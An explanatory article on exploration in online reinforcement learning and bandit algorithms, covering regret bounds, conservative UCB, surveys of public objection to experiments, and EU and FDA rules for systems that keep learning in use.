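# Exploration and exploitation in online reinforcement learning when actions must stay predictable

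## What exploration is and what it means for actions to be predictable

In online reinforcement learning, a computer system learns how to act from the rewards that follow its own actions, while people are already using it. For example, a news site can learn which headlines draw clicks by showing them to readers. The site gets a result only for the headline it showed, so it sometimes has to show one that its current estimates do not rank best, to learn how readers respond to it. This is called exploration, and taking the action that current estimates rank best is called exploitation. In 1933, William Thompson raised the question of how to divide a run between the two. He had clinical trials in mind, where learning about a drug means giving it to somebody.

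Exploration conflicts with people's desire to know beforehand what a deployed system will do and how badly it can perform. The extent of the conflict depends on what "know beforehand" means and on who wants to know.

### A website with two pages

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) gives an example that applies well to a website. Page A carries an advert that pays the site exactly 50 cents per visitor. Page B carries an offer that pays the site a dollar if the visitor takes it and nothing otherwise. Three in four visitors take it, so B earns an average of 75 cents per visitor, but nobody at the site knows that yet. The site shows each page once, then always shows the page with the higher average payment so far.

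With probability 1/4 the first visitor to page B turns the offer down. B's average is now zero, A's is 50 cents, and the third visitor gets A. A pays 50 cents again, as it always does, so A's average never moves. B's average never moves either, because nobody sees B again. The site loses 25 cents on every later visitor, a quarter of a million dollars per million visitors, and nothing in its records looks amiss. (Foster and Rakhlin count only a refusal by B's very first visitor. A bad streak a little later does the same damage, which brings the chance of getting stuck to at least one in three.)

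From then on the site is almost perfectly predictable, but it never corrects its mistake. More visitors don't help, because they only add data about A. The same greedy rule would work fine if each visit revealed what both pages would have earned. The problem comes entirely from seeing only one page's result per visit, and its severity depends on the business. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) compares a news site, a shop and an investor. The news site learns nothing about the headlines it did not show. A shop testing prices learns a little about prices it did not offer, because a customer who buys at ten dollars would also have bought at eight. An investor who buys one stock can look up how all the others did that day, and so can learn about them without buying them.

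### The definitions

The website's problem is a bandit problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". There are K actions, or arms, and T rounds. In each round t, the system picks an arm aₜ and receives a random reward rₜ from that arm's fixed distribution. The mean reward of arm a is μ(a), and the highest of these means is μ*. Picking an arm affects later rounds only through what the system learns.

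A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of taking action a in situation s. A deterministic policy puts probability 1 on a single action in each situation. The plain bandit has only one situation. If the site has a visitor's location or device before it picks a page, situations differ, and the problem becomes a contextual bandit.

Online reinforcement learning adds a rule F that turns everything recorded so far into the next policy:

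πₜ₊₁ = F(s₁, a₁, r₁, …, sₜ, aₜ, rₜ)

A policy update is any change to the policy in use. F does not have to update the policy after every round, and the policy stays fixed between updates.

In a Markov decision process, actions also change the situation, called the state. The process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a), and a probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. A policy's value is its expected total reward over H steps, V(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H]. The website becomes a Markov decision process if the page a visitor sees today affects whether she comes back tomorrow. A bandit is a Markov decision process with one state. Exploration is riskier with many states, because a single exploratory action can lead to a state from which no later action can get back.

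Regret is the reward lost, over a run, compared with always taking the best action:

R(T) = μ*·T − Σₜ μ(aₜ)

Regret can also be written in a form that is often easier to use. Let Δ(a) = μ* − μ(a) be the gap between arm a and the best arm, and n(a) the number of rounds in which the system chose arm a. Then R(T) = Σₐ Δ(a)·n(a), so regret depends on how often the system took each worse action and how much worse that action was. For a Markov decision process in which the system starts afresh M times, regret is the sum of V(π*) − V(πₘ) over the M attempts, where π* is the best policy and πₘ is the policy used on attempt m. An operator cannot compute regret from a log, because it depends on μ*, which the operator does not know, so regret is used to analyse a rule on paper or in simulation.

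Most of the exact results on exploration concern bandits, which are problems where each round involves one decision. Foster and Rakhlin regard the theory of these problems as essentially complete, at least for worst-case questions, and they list Uber, Adyen and Expedia among the companies with documented uses of one contextual bandit method. They call the theory a frontier where decisions unfold over many steps, and they think it is unclear how much deliberate exploration matters there in practice. A bandit theorem is therefore good evidence about one-decision problems, such as choosing what a website shows a visitor, but weaker evidence about multi-step problems, such as controlling a robot.

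### Four rules for exploring

Suppose now that both pages get clicks, page A from 50 percent of its visitors and page B from 60 percent. The site will have a million visitors. That total is known in advance, but the two click rates are not. Each visitor who sees page A adds a tenth of a click to the regret.

Explore-then-commit splits the run in two. The site first shows the pages in turn, N times each. It then compares the averages and shows the winner to everybody else. The first phase is pure exploration in the plain sense: the site picks pages only for what they teach, whatever it loses meanwhile. (The technical literature also uses "pure exploration" for a narrower problem, that of finding the best arm with as few tries as possible, or as reliably as possible within a fixed number of tries, when only the final answer counts.)

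The difficulty is choosing N. With N = 100, the site commits to the worse page about one time in thirteen, and when it does, it loses nearly 100,000 clicks. For a site that does not know the rates, Slivkins derives N = T^(2/3)·(ln T)^(1/3), which is about 24,000 here. Committing to the wrong page is then almost impossible, but showing page A to 24,000 people loses the site 2,400 clicks. If the site knew beforehand that the gap was a tenth, it could use a far smaller N.

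Epsilon-greedy spreads exploration over the whole run. At each visit, the site shows the page with the higher average with probability 1 − ε, and picks a page uniformly at random with probability ε. If ε stays at 0.1, about 50,000 of the million visitors get page A through random picks, which loses 5,000 clicks, and the losses continue at the same rate for as long as the site runs the algorithm. Textbooks therefore reduce ε over time. Slivkins has it fall roughly as t^(−1/3), which gives regret of the same order as explore-then-commit, but with a bound that holds at every point of the run. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, report a faster schedule, ε = K/(d²t), under which regret grows only with the logarithm of the run's length. However, d must be smaller than the gap between the best page and the next best,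 and performance falls off quickly if d is not close to that gap, so the site would need to know the size of the gap before it knows which page is better.

UCB, short for upper confidence bound, scores each page by adding a margin for uncertainty to its average so far, and shows the page with the higher score. In the version that Slivkins analyses, the margin is √(2 ln T / n(a)), which shrinks as page a gets more visitors. Suppose the log holds 1,000 visits to page B with 600 clicks and 300 visits to page A with 150 clicks. B scores 0.60 + 0.17 = 0.77, and A scores 0.50 + 0.30 = 0.80. The next visitor gets page A, although its average is lower, because the site has less evidence about it. If A keeps getting clicks from half its visitors, its margin narrows and the site returns to B after about 90 more visits to A. A page can score high because it has done well or because few people have seen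 it, and either is a reason to show it.

Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each page's unknown click rate. In the classic version, every rate from 0 to 1 starts out equally likely, and each click or non-click shifts that page's distribution. At each visit the computer draws a rate at random from each page's distribution and shows the page with the higher draw. A page's chance of being shown therefore equals the probability, given the evidence so far, that it is the best one. For page A in the log just described, that probability is roughly one in a thousand, so Thompson sampling almost certainly shows page B, whereas UCB is certain to show page A. Over a long run the two methods do about equally well. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that Thompson sampling attains essentially the same regret as their bound for UCB, although the proofs came almost eighty years after the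 method.

The first two rules fix their exploration schedule without looking at the rewards, which Slivkins considers a big flaw. Their worst-case regret grows as T^(2/3). UCB's grows as the square root of T, apart from a logarithmic factor, and Foster and Rakhlin show that no rule can do better than the square root on every problem. For a million visitors, these rates give 10,000 and 1,000, ignoring constants and the logarithmic factor. So even in the simplest problem, exploring on a schedule that the site could publish before launch leads to higher worst-case regret.

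### What an observer with the full log can foresee

Imagine an auditor who knows which rule the site runs and holds the complete record of pages and clicks.

Under explore-then-commit, she hardly needs the record. Before the site opens, she can list the first 48,000 pages it will show. After that, the site shows the same page until the end, and she only has to wait to learn which page that is.

Under epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1, she can name the page with the higher average and say that it will appear with probability 0.95, because the random pick also lands on it half the time. She can also say roughly how many visitors will get a random page over the next month, but not which ones.

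With UCB, she can predict exactly which page the next visitor will see, unless there is a tie. From the log above, she can also tell that the next 19 visitors will all get page A whatever they do, because A's score would still be ahead after 18 visits in a row without a click. After that, each choice depends on clicks that have not happened yet, so she can only forecast which page UCB would show for each possible sequence of clicks.

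With Thompson sampling, she can get only a probability for the next page. An engineer who also has the random number generator's seed could compute the draw and name the page, so how predictable the choice is depends on what the observer has access to. If the site records the probability with which it showed each page, an analyst can divide each observed reward by that probability to get an unbiased estimate of what a page would have earned had everybody seen it. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi build an algorithm on this method, which requires every page to have some chance of appearing.

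Exact predictability also lets an opponent exploit the system. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi consider a rigged casino, where an opponent sets the payoffs. If the player's rule is deterministic, the opponent can simulate it from the start and put the loss on whichever machine the player is about to choose. Over n rounds, the player then does worse than the best single machine by at least n/2, which is half a million in a million rounds. Exp3, a randomised rule, keeps the expected shortfall on two machines to about 1,700 over the same million rounds, against any sequence of payoffs that the opponent fixed beforehand. This matters where someone gains by steering what the system learns, but has little bearing on a site with honest traffic.

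### Why exploration can thin out but not stop

All four rules go on showing the worse page for a while, and it is natural to ask whether a cleverer one could stop early. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins settled this in 1985. Their bound uses a measure of how hard it is to tell two click rates apart, the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

kl(p, q) = p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

It is zero when the rates are equal and grows as they separate. The theorem covers every rule that is good across the board, meaning that on any set of click rates the expected number of tries of each worse action grows more slowly than any power of T. *A Finite-Time Analysis of Multi-armed Bandits Problems with Kullback-Leibler Divergences* (2011) gives the result as a count. As the run gets long, such a rule must try each worse action a, in expectation, at least about

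ln T / kl(μ(a), μ*)

times. For rates of 0.5 and 0.6 the divergence is 0.5·ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.0204. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8. Dividing gives about 680 tries of the worse page in a million rounds, which costs some 68 clicks.

Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi present a proof that compares the real website with an imaginary one, where page A's true rate is slightly above 0.6 and A is the better page. A rule that performs well on every website must show A nearly all the time on the imaginary one. But the rule has only its log to use, and if it has shown A just a few times, the log looks much the same on both websites. Each visit to A adds about 0.0204 on average to the logarithm of the odds between them. After 680 visits the odds are about a million to one, and only then is the chance of confusing the two websites small enough to accept with a million visitors.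 A rule that stops showing A earlier saves a few clicks on the real website but loses far too many, on average, on the imaginary one.

The 680 indicates the scale of the count but isn't guaranteed for this run, because the theorem describes the limit as T grows. Practical rules show page A more often. UCB with the margin given above would show it about 2,500 times if the averages equaled their true values. A later variant, KL-UCB, builds its margin from the divergence itself, which brings the leading term down to the bound. The gap between the pages' rates affects the count far more than such refinements do. If the rates were 0.50 and 0.51, the count would rise from 680 to about 69,000.

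A logarithm grows slowly but without limit, so a rule that is good across the board never stops trying the worse page, A. For a rule working exactly at the bound, going from one million visitors to ten million adds only about 113 tries of page A, and around the millionth visitor about one person in 20,000 sees it. That rate is negligible for most purposes, but not for anyone who needs to be able to say that the system no longer experiments. Explore-then-commit does stop, but it has to know the length of the run at the start to choose N sensibly, and it shows page A on 24,000 early visits before it commits.

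### Predictable in what sense, and to whom

So far "predictable" has mostly meant that someone can say what the next action will be. People who ask for a predictable system often want something else, and the word is used for at least six different properties.

- The total can have a floor under it. The system may explore only as long as its performance never falls more than a set amount below that of a baseline, the existing policy whose results are known and acceptable. This is predictability for the operator, who answers for the total. It promises nothing to the individual visitor on whom the exploring falls.
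- The set of permitted actions can be small. If lawyers and designers have approved both pages, nobody will ever see a third. A regulator can check this without understanding the learning rule at all, and it is the one property on the list that protects each person separately. Which of the permitted actions a given person will meet stays open.
- Policy updates can be rare. Between updates the policy stands still, so a testing team can examine the very thing that is running. A fixed policy can still be a random one: a site that shows page A to one visitor in twenty, chosen by lot, has a perfectly stable policy and surprises people all day.
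- Two runs can produce the same actions. A replicable algorithm, given the same internal random numbers, very probably takes the same actions on two runs even though the rewards come out differently. Investigators who want to reproduce an incident care about this, as do scientists who want to repeat a trial. A visitor sees one run and cannot tell.
- Runs can differ little in how they turn out. A small average regret is compatible with an occasional disaster, and UCB and Thompson sampling both leave room for runs that go much worse than the average. The person with a stake here is an operator who gets only one run. A statistician who wants to analyse the data afterwards has a related interest, that the number of uses of each action should settle near a fixed value.
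- An onlooker can foresee the behaviour. She has no log and no knowledge of the rule, only what she has watched the system do. To a visitor who gets page B on Monday and page A on Tuesday, UCB is exactly as capricious as Thompson sampling, although the auditor could have named both pages in advance.

A system can have some of these properties without the others. The site that got stuck on its 50-cent page has several. It never shows an unapproved page, and once it is stuck its policy never changes, so regular visitors know which page they will see. It also has a revenue floor. Because the greedy rule drops page B as soon as B's average falls below 50 cents, the site's total revenue never falls more than 50 cents behind what page A alone would have earned. But its behavior varies between runs. At least a third of such sites end up on page A for good, and most of the others stay with page B.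 The two outcomes differ by a quarter of a million dollars per million visitors, and which one a site reaches depends on how a few early visitors happened to respond.

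## Why people and regulators object to experiments in live use

A learning rule that sometimes shows visitors the worse of two web pages does them very little harm, but the same rule is much harder to defend when it picks a drug dose or an ambulance route. In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) discuss autonomous experimentation, their term for software making the experimental choices that a researcher would otherwise make. They apply three principles that American research ethics has used since the Belmont Report of 1979: respect for persons (protect users' autonomy), beneficence (keep the risk to users low) and justice (spread the risk fairly). They consider the matter urgent because autonomous experimentation affects transport and healthcare, on which large populations depend.

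### What exploring can cost the person it falls on

Regret is a sum, so small gains to many people can offset a large loss to one. A dosing system that badly injures one patient in its first week and then treats ten thousand others slightly better may end up with low regret despite the injury. This is a strong reason to prevent the system from taking dangerous actions, but a weaker reason to forbid exploration altogether. If every permitted dose is one that a competent doctor might have chosen, exploration adds little to patients' existing risks.

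Even small losses raise a question of fairness. When a site explores, the current visitor bears any loss, and later visitors benefit. Regular visitors also benefit from what the site learned from earlier visitors, but someone who visits only once, in the first week, gets little of that benefit.

The burden can also fall unevenly on groups. Suppose a site learns separately about two groups of readers, one of a million people and one of 10,000, and in both groups 50 percent of readers click on one page and 60 percent on the other. By Lai and Robbins's bound, the site has to show the worse page to about 680 readers in the large group, or one in 1,500, and about 450 in the small one, or one in 22. This happens without anyone intending it, because learning about a small group takes nearly as many tries as learning about a large one. Pooling the data would spread the burden more evenly, but only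 if the two groups respond alike, which the site doesn't know beforehand.

People also seem to object to experiments run without their consent. Social media platforms that run A/B tests (randomised comparisons of two versions) do not ask users to agree and rarely tell them, according to *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication*. In a survey of US residents about political scientists' field experiments, *Subjects and scholars views on the ethics of political science field experiments* found that for some designs up to half of respondents would rather stay out of a study that lacked their express consent. Consent is harder to ask for when a system keeps learning, because the operator cannot tell users what odds they will face next month, whereas a researcher can describe two conditions and the odds of being assigned to each. If many users decline,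 the system learns only about those who agreed.

People also plan around the systems they use. A commuter's navigation app might send her down a little-known road on one working morning in twenty, chosen at random. If that road takes 15 minutes longer, her average loss is 45 seconds a day, which is the loss regret measures. But she can't tell which morning it will be, so she either leaves 15 minutes early every day or arrives late about once a month. The app's designers could prevent most of this disruption by notifying her the night before, without reducing exploration. A policy update can upset her plans in the same way even if the app never explores.

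### Surveys about comparing two acceptable options

One would expect most objections to disappear if the system chose only between options that people accept. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, report that they often don't. One of their examples is Pearson Education, which gave schools three versions of its teaching software. Two showed students encouraging messages and the third showed none. The test drew public criticism, although Meyer and colleagues knew of no complaint about the earlier software, which had no messages either. (Students who got no encouragement attempted more problems.)

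To see whether this was a general pattern, Meyer and colleagues ran 16 survey studies with 5,873 people. Most were US residents recruited online through Amazon Mechanical Turk and Pollfish, and the rest were healthcare staff at Geisinger, a large US health system. Each participant read one short story about a decision and rated the decision from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). The decision-maker in the story either gave everyone option A, gave everyone option B, or compared A and B in a randomised experiment.

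The first study had 413 participants and concerned a hospital director who wants to reduce deadly catheter infections. He can print the standard safety precautions on doctors' ID badges or on posters in the treatment rooms. The badges got an average rating of 3.93 and the posters 4.35, but an experiment comparing the two got only 2.74. The experiment's rating was 0.94 standard deviations (Cohen's d) below that of the badges and 1.32 below that of the posters.

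Medicine might be a special case, so the group tested seven other topics with another 2,270 people. The percentages below are the shares of participants who rated the decision inappropriate.

| Scenario | Option A for all | Option B for all | Experiment | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer genetic testing | 15.5% | 8.8% | 21.2% | 0.53 |
| Autonomous vehicle design | 11.5% | 19.0% | 28.0% | 0.44 |
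| Retirement plans | 19.4% | 19.4% | 36.8% | 0.42 |
| Recruiting health workers | 9.4% | 9.9% | 16.7% | 0.39 |
| Poverty relief | 24.0% | 10.7% | 35.0% | 0.42 |
| Teacher well-being | 12.1% | 27.8% | 31.7% | 0.41 |
| Basic income | 20.6% | 18.9% | 21.9% | 0.09 |

The effect appeared in six of the seven and was about half the size of the hospital result.

Another scenario resembles a bandit problem. A doctor prescribes one of two approved blood pressure drugs, known only as A and B, so readers have no reason to prefer either. Readers still rated the experiment 0.96 standard deviations lower. In a later version, patients at a walk-in clinic see whichever doctor is free, and some doctors prescribe A while others prescribe B, so chance already decides which drug each patient gets. The effect shrank to 0.64 on Mechanical Turk and to a borderline 0.15 on Pollfish. Among the Geisinger staff, the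 effect was 0.86 for the infection scenario and 0.87 for the drug scenario, so professional knowledge did not remove the objection.

Some participants also learned that the decision-maker would later give everybody whichever option had worked better. Across 1,302 people in six studies, this information made almost no difference to ratings of the experiment (d = 0.02). The argument that online learning benefits later users may therefore do little to persuade people who object to it.

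Participants gave various reasons, none of which accounts for most of the effect. Of those who read about an experiment, 18 percent complained that nobody had asked or informed the people affected. Fewer than 1 percent of those who read about a policy for everyone made this complaint, although nobody had asked the people in those stories either. Another 24 percent objected to experimenting as such, for instance to treating people as "guinea pigs". In the four studies where the group coded the comments, about 9.5 percent of all participants thought that experts already knew, or ought to know, which option was best.

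### The dispute over what the ratings mean

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) answered in *Experimentation Aversion* that much of the pattern could arise among people who have nothing against experiments. They give the example of two desserts, one with dairy and one with peanuts. If 30 percent of guests can't eat dairy and another 30 percent can't eat peanuts, 30 percent would object to giving everyone the same dessert, whichever it is, but 60 percent would object to handing the two out at random.

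The table above fits this explanation fairly well. In six of the seven rows, fewer people objected to the experiment than the combined total for A and B, and in the poverty row the two figures are almost equal. The combined total is an upper limit on how many people object to at least one option, because it counts anyone who objects to both twice. A proper test must compare each person's rating of the experiment with their rating of the option they like less.

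Meyer's participants had rated only one decision each, so Dietvorst and colleagues had to approximate paired ratings. They asked 99 new people to rate both options in each scenario, found a correlation of 0.33 between the two ratings, and used it to pair answers from the original data. In these artificial pairs, the less-liked option averaged 3.44 and the experiment averaged 3.48. In this analysis, the effect disappeared in all seven scenarios.

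They criticised the wording of the hospital and drug scenarios but did not re-analyse them. In the experiment version of the hospital scenario, the director knows of two ways to prevent deaths and withholds one from each patient for no stated reason, whereas the other versions each mention only one. In the drug scenario, Doctor Jones seems unsure how to treat his patients only in the experiment version, where he may also be breaking the law by running a trial without oversight.

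Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), whose team overlapped with Meyer's, collected the missing data in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* by having 1,955 people rate all three decisions side by side, in five scenarios. In four scenarios, the experiment scored below the option that each person liked less, including 3.33 against 3.63 for the infection story and 3.17 against 3.65 for genetic testing. Genetic testing and retirement plans were among the scenarios where the artificial pairs had shown no such difference. In the fifth scenario, autonomous vehicles, the experiment scored higher, at 3.62 against 3.31.

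Participants were more divided than the averages suggest. Over the five studies, 44 percent ranked the experiment worst of the three decisions, but 37 percent ranked it best, and at the walk-in clinic 59 percent ranked it best. About a quarter objected to the experiment but to neither option. This result answers the statistical criticism but not the complaint about wording, and Dietvorst and colleagues had said beforehand that it would not answer that complaint.

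Wording seems to matter a good deal. Mažar, Elbæk and Mitkidis (2023), in *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, repeated one of the original studies exactly and ran six altered versions, with 5,200 participants across them all. They varied the phrasing, the tense of the story, the recruitment platforms and the countries. According to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, only the exact repeat reproduced the effect. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that the altered versions changed many things at once, so nobody can tell which change mattered. They added that some measures did show the effect, and that readers of the long new descriptions may have stopped paying attention.

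The largest clinical sample comes from Vogt, Heck and colleagues (2024), in *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, who surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 laypeople between August 2020 and February 2021. People rated experiments on mask rules, safety checklists and ventilator positioning below whichever of the two options being compared they liked less, with effect sizes of 0.17 to 0.56. For new COVID-19 drugs and vaccines, the effect sizes were 0.04 to 0.12, too small to distinguish from zero. One explanation, which the group proposed in advance, is that people could not assume experts already knew how to treat a new disease. Depending on the scenario, 28 to 57 percent of participants rated the experiment below both options, and 6 to 35 percent rated it above both.

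A substantial minority of Americans object to some experiments that compare options they would accept separately, most clearly in stories about hospitals. Whether people dislike experiments in general is less certain.

### From survey answers to real users

Each participant judged a single decision that a fictional manager made about strangers. A person who depends on a system uses it repeatedly, can compare its behavior with last week's, and can stop using it, as patients in phone-based health trials do when the prompts become a burden. None of these surveys measured whether anyone gave up a service after learning of an experiment.

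The fictional experiments also differ from a learning system. Most of the stories describe a trial that assigns people by chance and ends with a decision. UCB or Thompson sampling shifts people toward the better option as evidence comes in, and has no set end date. The shift might make the system more acceptable and the lack of an end date might make it less acceptable, but the surveys covered neither feature. Asking for consent would not necessarily remove the objections either. Vogt and colleagues mention separate work of theirs in which substantial shares of people objected even when they read that consent would be obtained.

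Answers about hypothetical trials are still useful evidence. *Willingness to participate in pragmatic dialysis trials*, a survey of dialysis patients and doctors, warns that its respondents might decide differently about a real trial, but cites evidence that stated preferences are the best predictor of later enrolment. *Strengthening research preparedness for crises* offers some evidence from institutions, reporting that Norwegian government agencies found it easier to roll out programmes with uncertain effects on a large scale than to phase them in for study, partly because politicians feared that the public would not accept randomisation.

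Users rarely know that a platform is experimenting on them, so the surveys are probably most useful for predicting how people react when they learn of an experiment from a newspaper. An operator who restricts a system to approved options can't assume that people will also approve of the experiment. The surveys provide little evidence about day-to-day use, and none about practical problems such as a commuter being unable to plan her morning.

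### What the rules require

Regulators have a more practical difficulty, because approval rests on tests of a particular version and a system that keeps learning becomes a version that nobody has tested. SSRC's *Impact assessment of human algorithm feedback loops* claims that adaptive algorithms "cannot be tested for bias". That is too strong for a system that updates its policy every few months, but closer to the truth for one that changes after every user.

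The European Union's AI Act of 2024 allows systems to keep learning in use but regulates this in "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. A system that chooses headlines for a news site is not high-risk. Article 15(4) requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning in use to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and to take suitable measures against any feedback loop that remains.

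Such a loop can arise in lending because a lender sees repayments only from people it lent to. If its model wrongly rates some group as bad risks, the lender turns them down and never collects the data that would correct the model. The site that never went back to its 75-cent page had the same problem. The lender could collect the missing data by approving a few people the model rates as bad risks, so the article may give developers a reason to explore. But the article doesn't prescribe a remedy, and a developer could use outside data or human review instead.

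A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification" (Article 43(4)). Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning, and to its performance, do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

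These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, July 2026). The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and the later one is for AI in products covered by EU product-safety law.

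A manufacturer ordinarily needs a new review from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for any change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Since 2022 a statute has allowed the agency to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device, and changes that follow the plan need no further submission. The FDA's guidance of December 2024, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, divides such a plan into a description of the changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The changes should be few, specific and possible to test. They may include changes that software makes automatically and changes that differ from one hospital to another, if the description identifies them as such.

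Aviation is stricter. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, covers models that developers train and freeze before approval, and excludes learning in operation. An operator can record data in flight, and a manufacturer can use it to train a new version on the ground and submit that for approval, but the software on the aircraft does not change in the meantime.

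### Which updates of a hospital monitor fit the plan

A hypothetical monitor for adults in intensive care sounds an alarm when the estimated risk of collapse passes a threshold. The FDA has authorised it with a change plan that allows the manufacturer to retrain the model every quarter on new data from the same sensors, and allows the software at each hospital to move the threshold between 0.60 and 0.80. Before any change goes live, the new version must catch at least 90 percent of collapses in a fixed set of test records, with no more false alarms than the version in use.

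- A retrained model catches 92 percent with fewer false alarms. The manufacturer can release it under the plan and keep a record of the test.
- The next one catches 88 percent. It has failed the protocol, and the manufacturer has to keep the old version in use.
- One hospital's software moves its threshold from 0.70 to 0.65 and passes the test. This also fits, because the plan describes automatic changes that differ between hospitals.
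- The same software would do better, by its own estimates, at 0.55. That value lies outside the plan, and since it changes when nurses get a warning, the manufacturer would almost certainly need a new review.
- The manufacturer wants to add readings from a new blood-oxygen sensor. The plan covers only the existing sensors, so the ordinary rule applies again, and a new input to the risk estimate probably requires a review.
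- A children's ward wants to use the monitor. Children are a new patient population, which calls for a new review however well the model performs.

The quarterly retraining has a feedback problem that the test could miss. When the alarm sounds, nurses step in and often prevent the collapse. The record then shows an alarm with no collapse after it, which looks like a false alarm. A model trained on enough of these records will learn to stay silent for patients who need help. If the test records have the same flaw, the worse model will still pass the test. The manufacturer would have to log what the nurses did and account for it in both training and testing.

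By authorising the plan, the FDA has approved a range of thresholds and a procedure for changing the threshold within that range. No official reviews or approves the specific threshold for a patient before the software uses it. If each action needed approval, a doctor might have to sign off every change of threshold at the bedside. That would protect the individual patient better, but the software would learn only as fast as doctors could check its proposals, and they may reject the settings for which it has the least data.

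If the plan allows a range of thresholds, the evidence has to cover the least favorable one, because the learning rule may settle there or pass through it on the way to a better one. A manufacturer can make that easier by asking for a narrower range, say 0.68 to 0.72, but if the best threshold is 0.62, the monitor will never find it. The plan may also not be enough to permit exploration. Moving a threshold because past records support it is a device change, but randomly assigning patients to different thresholds to see who does better can count as a clinical investigation, which has its own rules on ethics review and consent.

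## Theorems on exploring without falling below a known baseline

Conservative exploration means exploring only while the total reward stays above a floor, set a fixed amount below what the baseline would have earned. Theorems on conservative exploration address whether a system can find the best action under this constraint, and how much reward the constraint makes it give up.

### A firm that must keep nine tenths of its revenue

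*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes a fictional company, Zonlex, whose website earns a little from every click. Its engineers have refined the landing page for years. The manager suspects that other pages would earn more, but the company needs cash, so its total revenue can never be more than 10 percent below what the current page would have earned by that point. Ordinary UCB tries every page early, when it has the least data, and could break that limit in the first week.

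The manager could test new pages on 10 percent of visitors, which would stay within the limit even if every new page earned nothing. But two pages with similar click rates take a long time to tell apart, and if the test stops early, the manager may never find the better one. The manager could instead show only the current page until the site has earned enough to cover any later loss, and then start testing new pages.

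Wu and colleagues looked for something better than either. Let the current page be arm 0, with mean reward μ₀, and let there be K alternatives. The share of revenue that the company can afford to lose is α, here 0.1. The constraint is

μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(aₜ) ≥ (1 − α)·μ₀·t for every round t

The budget is the left side minus the right side, and the constraint holds as long as the budget is never negative. Showing the default page always adds α·μ₀ to the budget, while showing a page that earns less than (1 − α)·μ₀ reduces it.

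The constraint applies to the pages' true average earnings, so actual earnings can still fall below the floor by chance. A site that showed only its current page, with a click rate of 0.5, would get fewer than 45 clicks from its first 100 visitors about 14 percent of the time. No learning rule can prevent this, so a manager with a payroll to meet needs a separate cash reserve.

### Conservative UCB, step by step

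The algorithm that Wu and colleagues propose, Conservative UCB, repeats five steps in every round.

1. It sets both the highest and the lowest plausible value of the default page to μ₀, which the company knows from long use.
2. For each alternative, it takes the average so far and adds and subtracts a margin. The simple version of the margin is √(2·ln(K·n³/δ)/n), where n is the number of times the site has shown that page. The lowest plausible value can't go below zero. With probability at least 1 − δ, every page's true value stays between its two limits throughout the run.
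3. It picks the page with the highest upper limit, exactly as UCB would. This page is the candidate.
4. It works out the lowest plausible budget if the site showed the candidate next. To do this it adds up the lower limits of all pages shown so far, and of the candidate, and subtracts (1 − α)·μ₀·t.
5. If the result is zero or more, the visitor gets the candidate. Otherwise the visitor gets the default page.

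Step 4 revalues the past in every round. When a page's lower limit rises, all its earlier showings count for more.

Wu and colleagues simulated a default with mean 0.5, one alternative with mean 0.6 and three with mean 0.4, at α = 0.1. Suppose these are click rates for web pages. The floor is then 0.45 clicks per visitor, and each showing of the default adds 0.05 to the budget. The lowest plausible click rate for a page nobody has seen is zero, so its first trial uses 0.45 of the budget. Nine showings of the default build up that amount, and the tenth visitor gets a new page. This returns the budget to zero, so the next trials go to visitors 20, 30 and 40. The number of default showings needed before the first trial is (1 − α)/α, which doesn't depend on the click rates. At α = 0.01, it would be 99.

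So Conservative UCB starts out as the 10 percent test that the manager had in mind, and it stays one for a long time. With δ = 0.0001 for a run of 10,000 visitors, the simple margin keeps the lower limit at zero for a page with an observed average of 0.6 until that page has had about 140 trials. UCB also tries the other three alternatives during this time. If every observed average equals the true rate, the good page's lower limit first rises above zero at around visitor 3,600, after about 3,250 visitors have seen the default.

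During this phase, anyone who knows α can predict which visitors will get an experimental page, because clicks affect which experimental page is shown but not when. Later, clicks affect the timing too, so, as with ordinary UCB, computing the next page requires the full log, not just the floor.

The algorithm is cautious mainly because it has so little data. The four alternatives average exactly 0.45 between them, so a site that showed them equally often would just meet the floor. One showing of the default is enough to offset a trial of a page with a rate of 0.4, but the algorithm requires nine because the data can't yet rule out that the page's rate is zero. The width of the margin therefore strongly affects how much the algorithm explores. Wu and colleagues also give a more refined margin, with which the first credit comes after about 48 trials instead of about 140. On the same assumption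 about averages, the default page then goes to roughly 3,400 of the 10,000 visitors. With the simple margin it goes to about 8,400, and the site does hardly better than if it had never explored.

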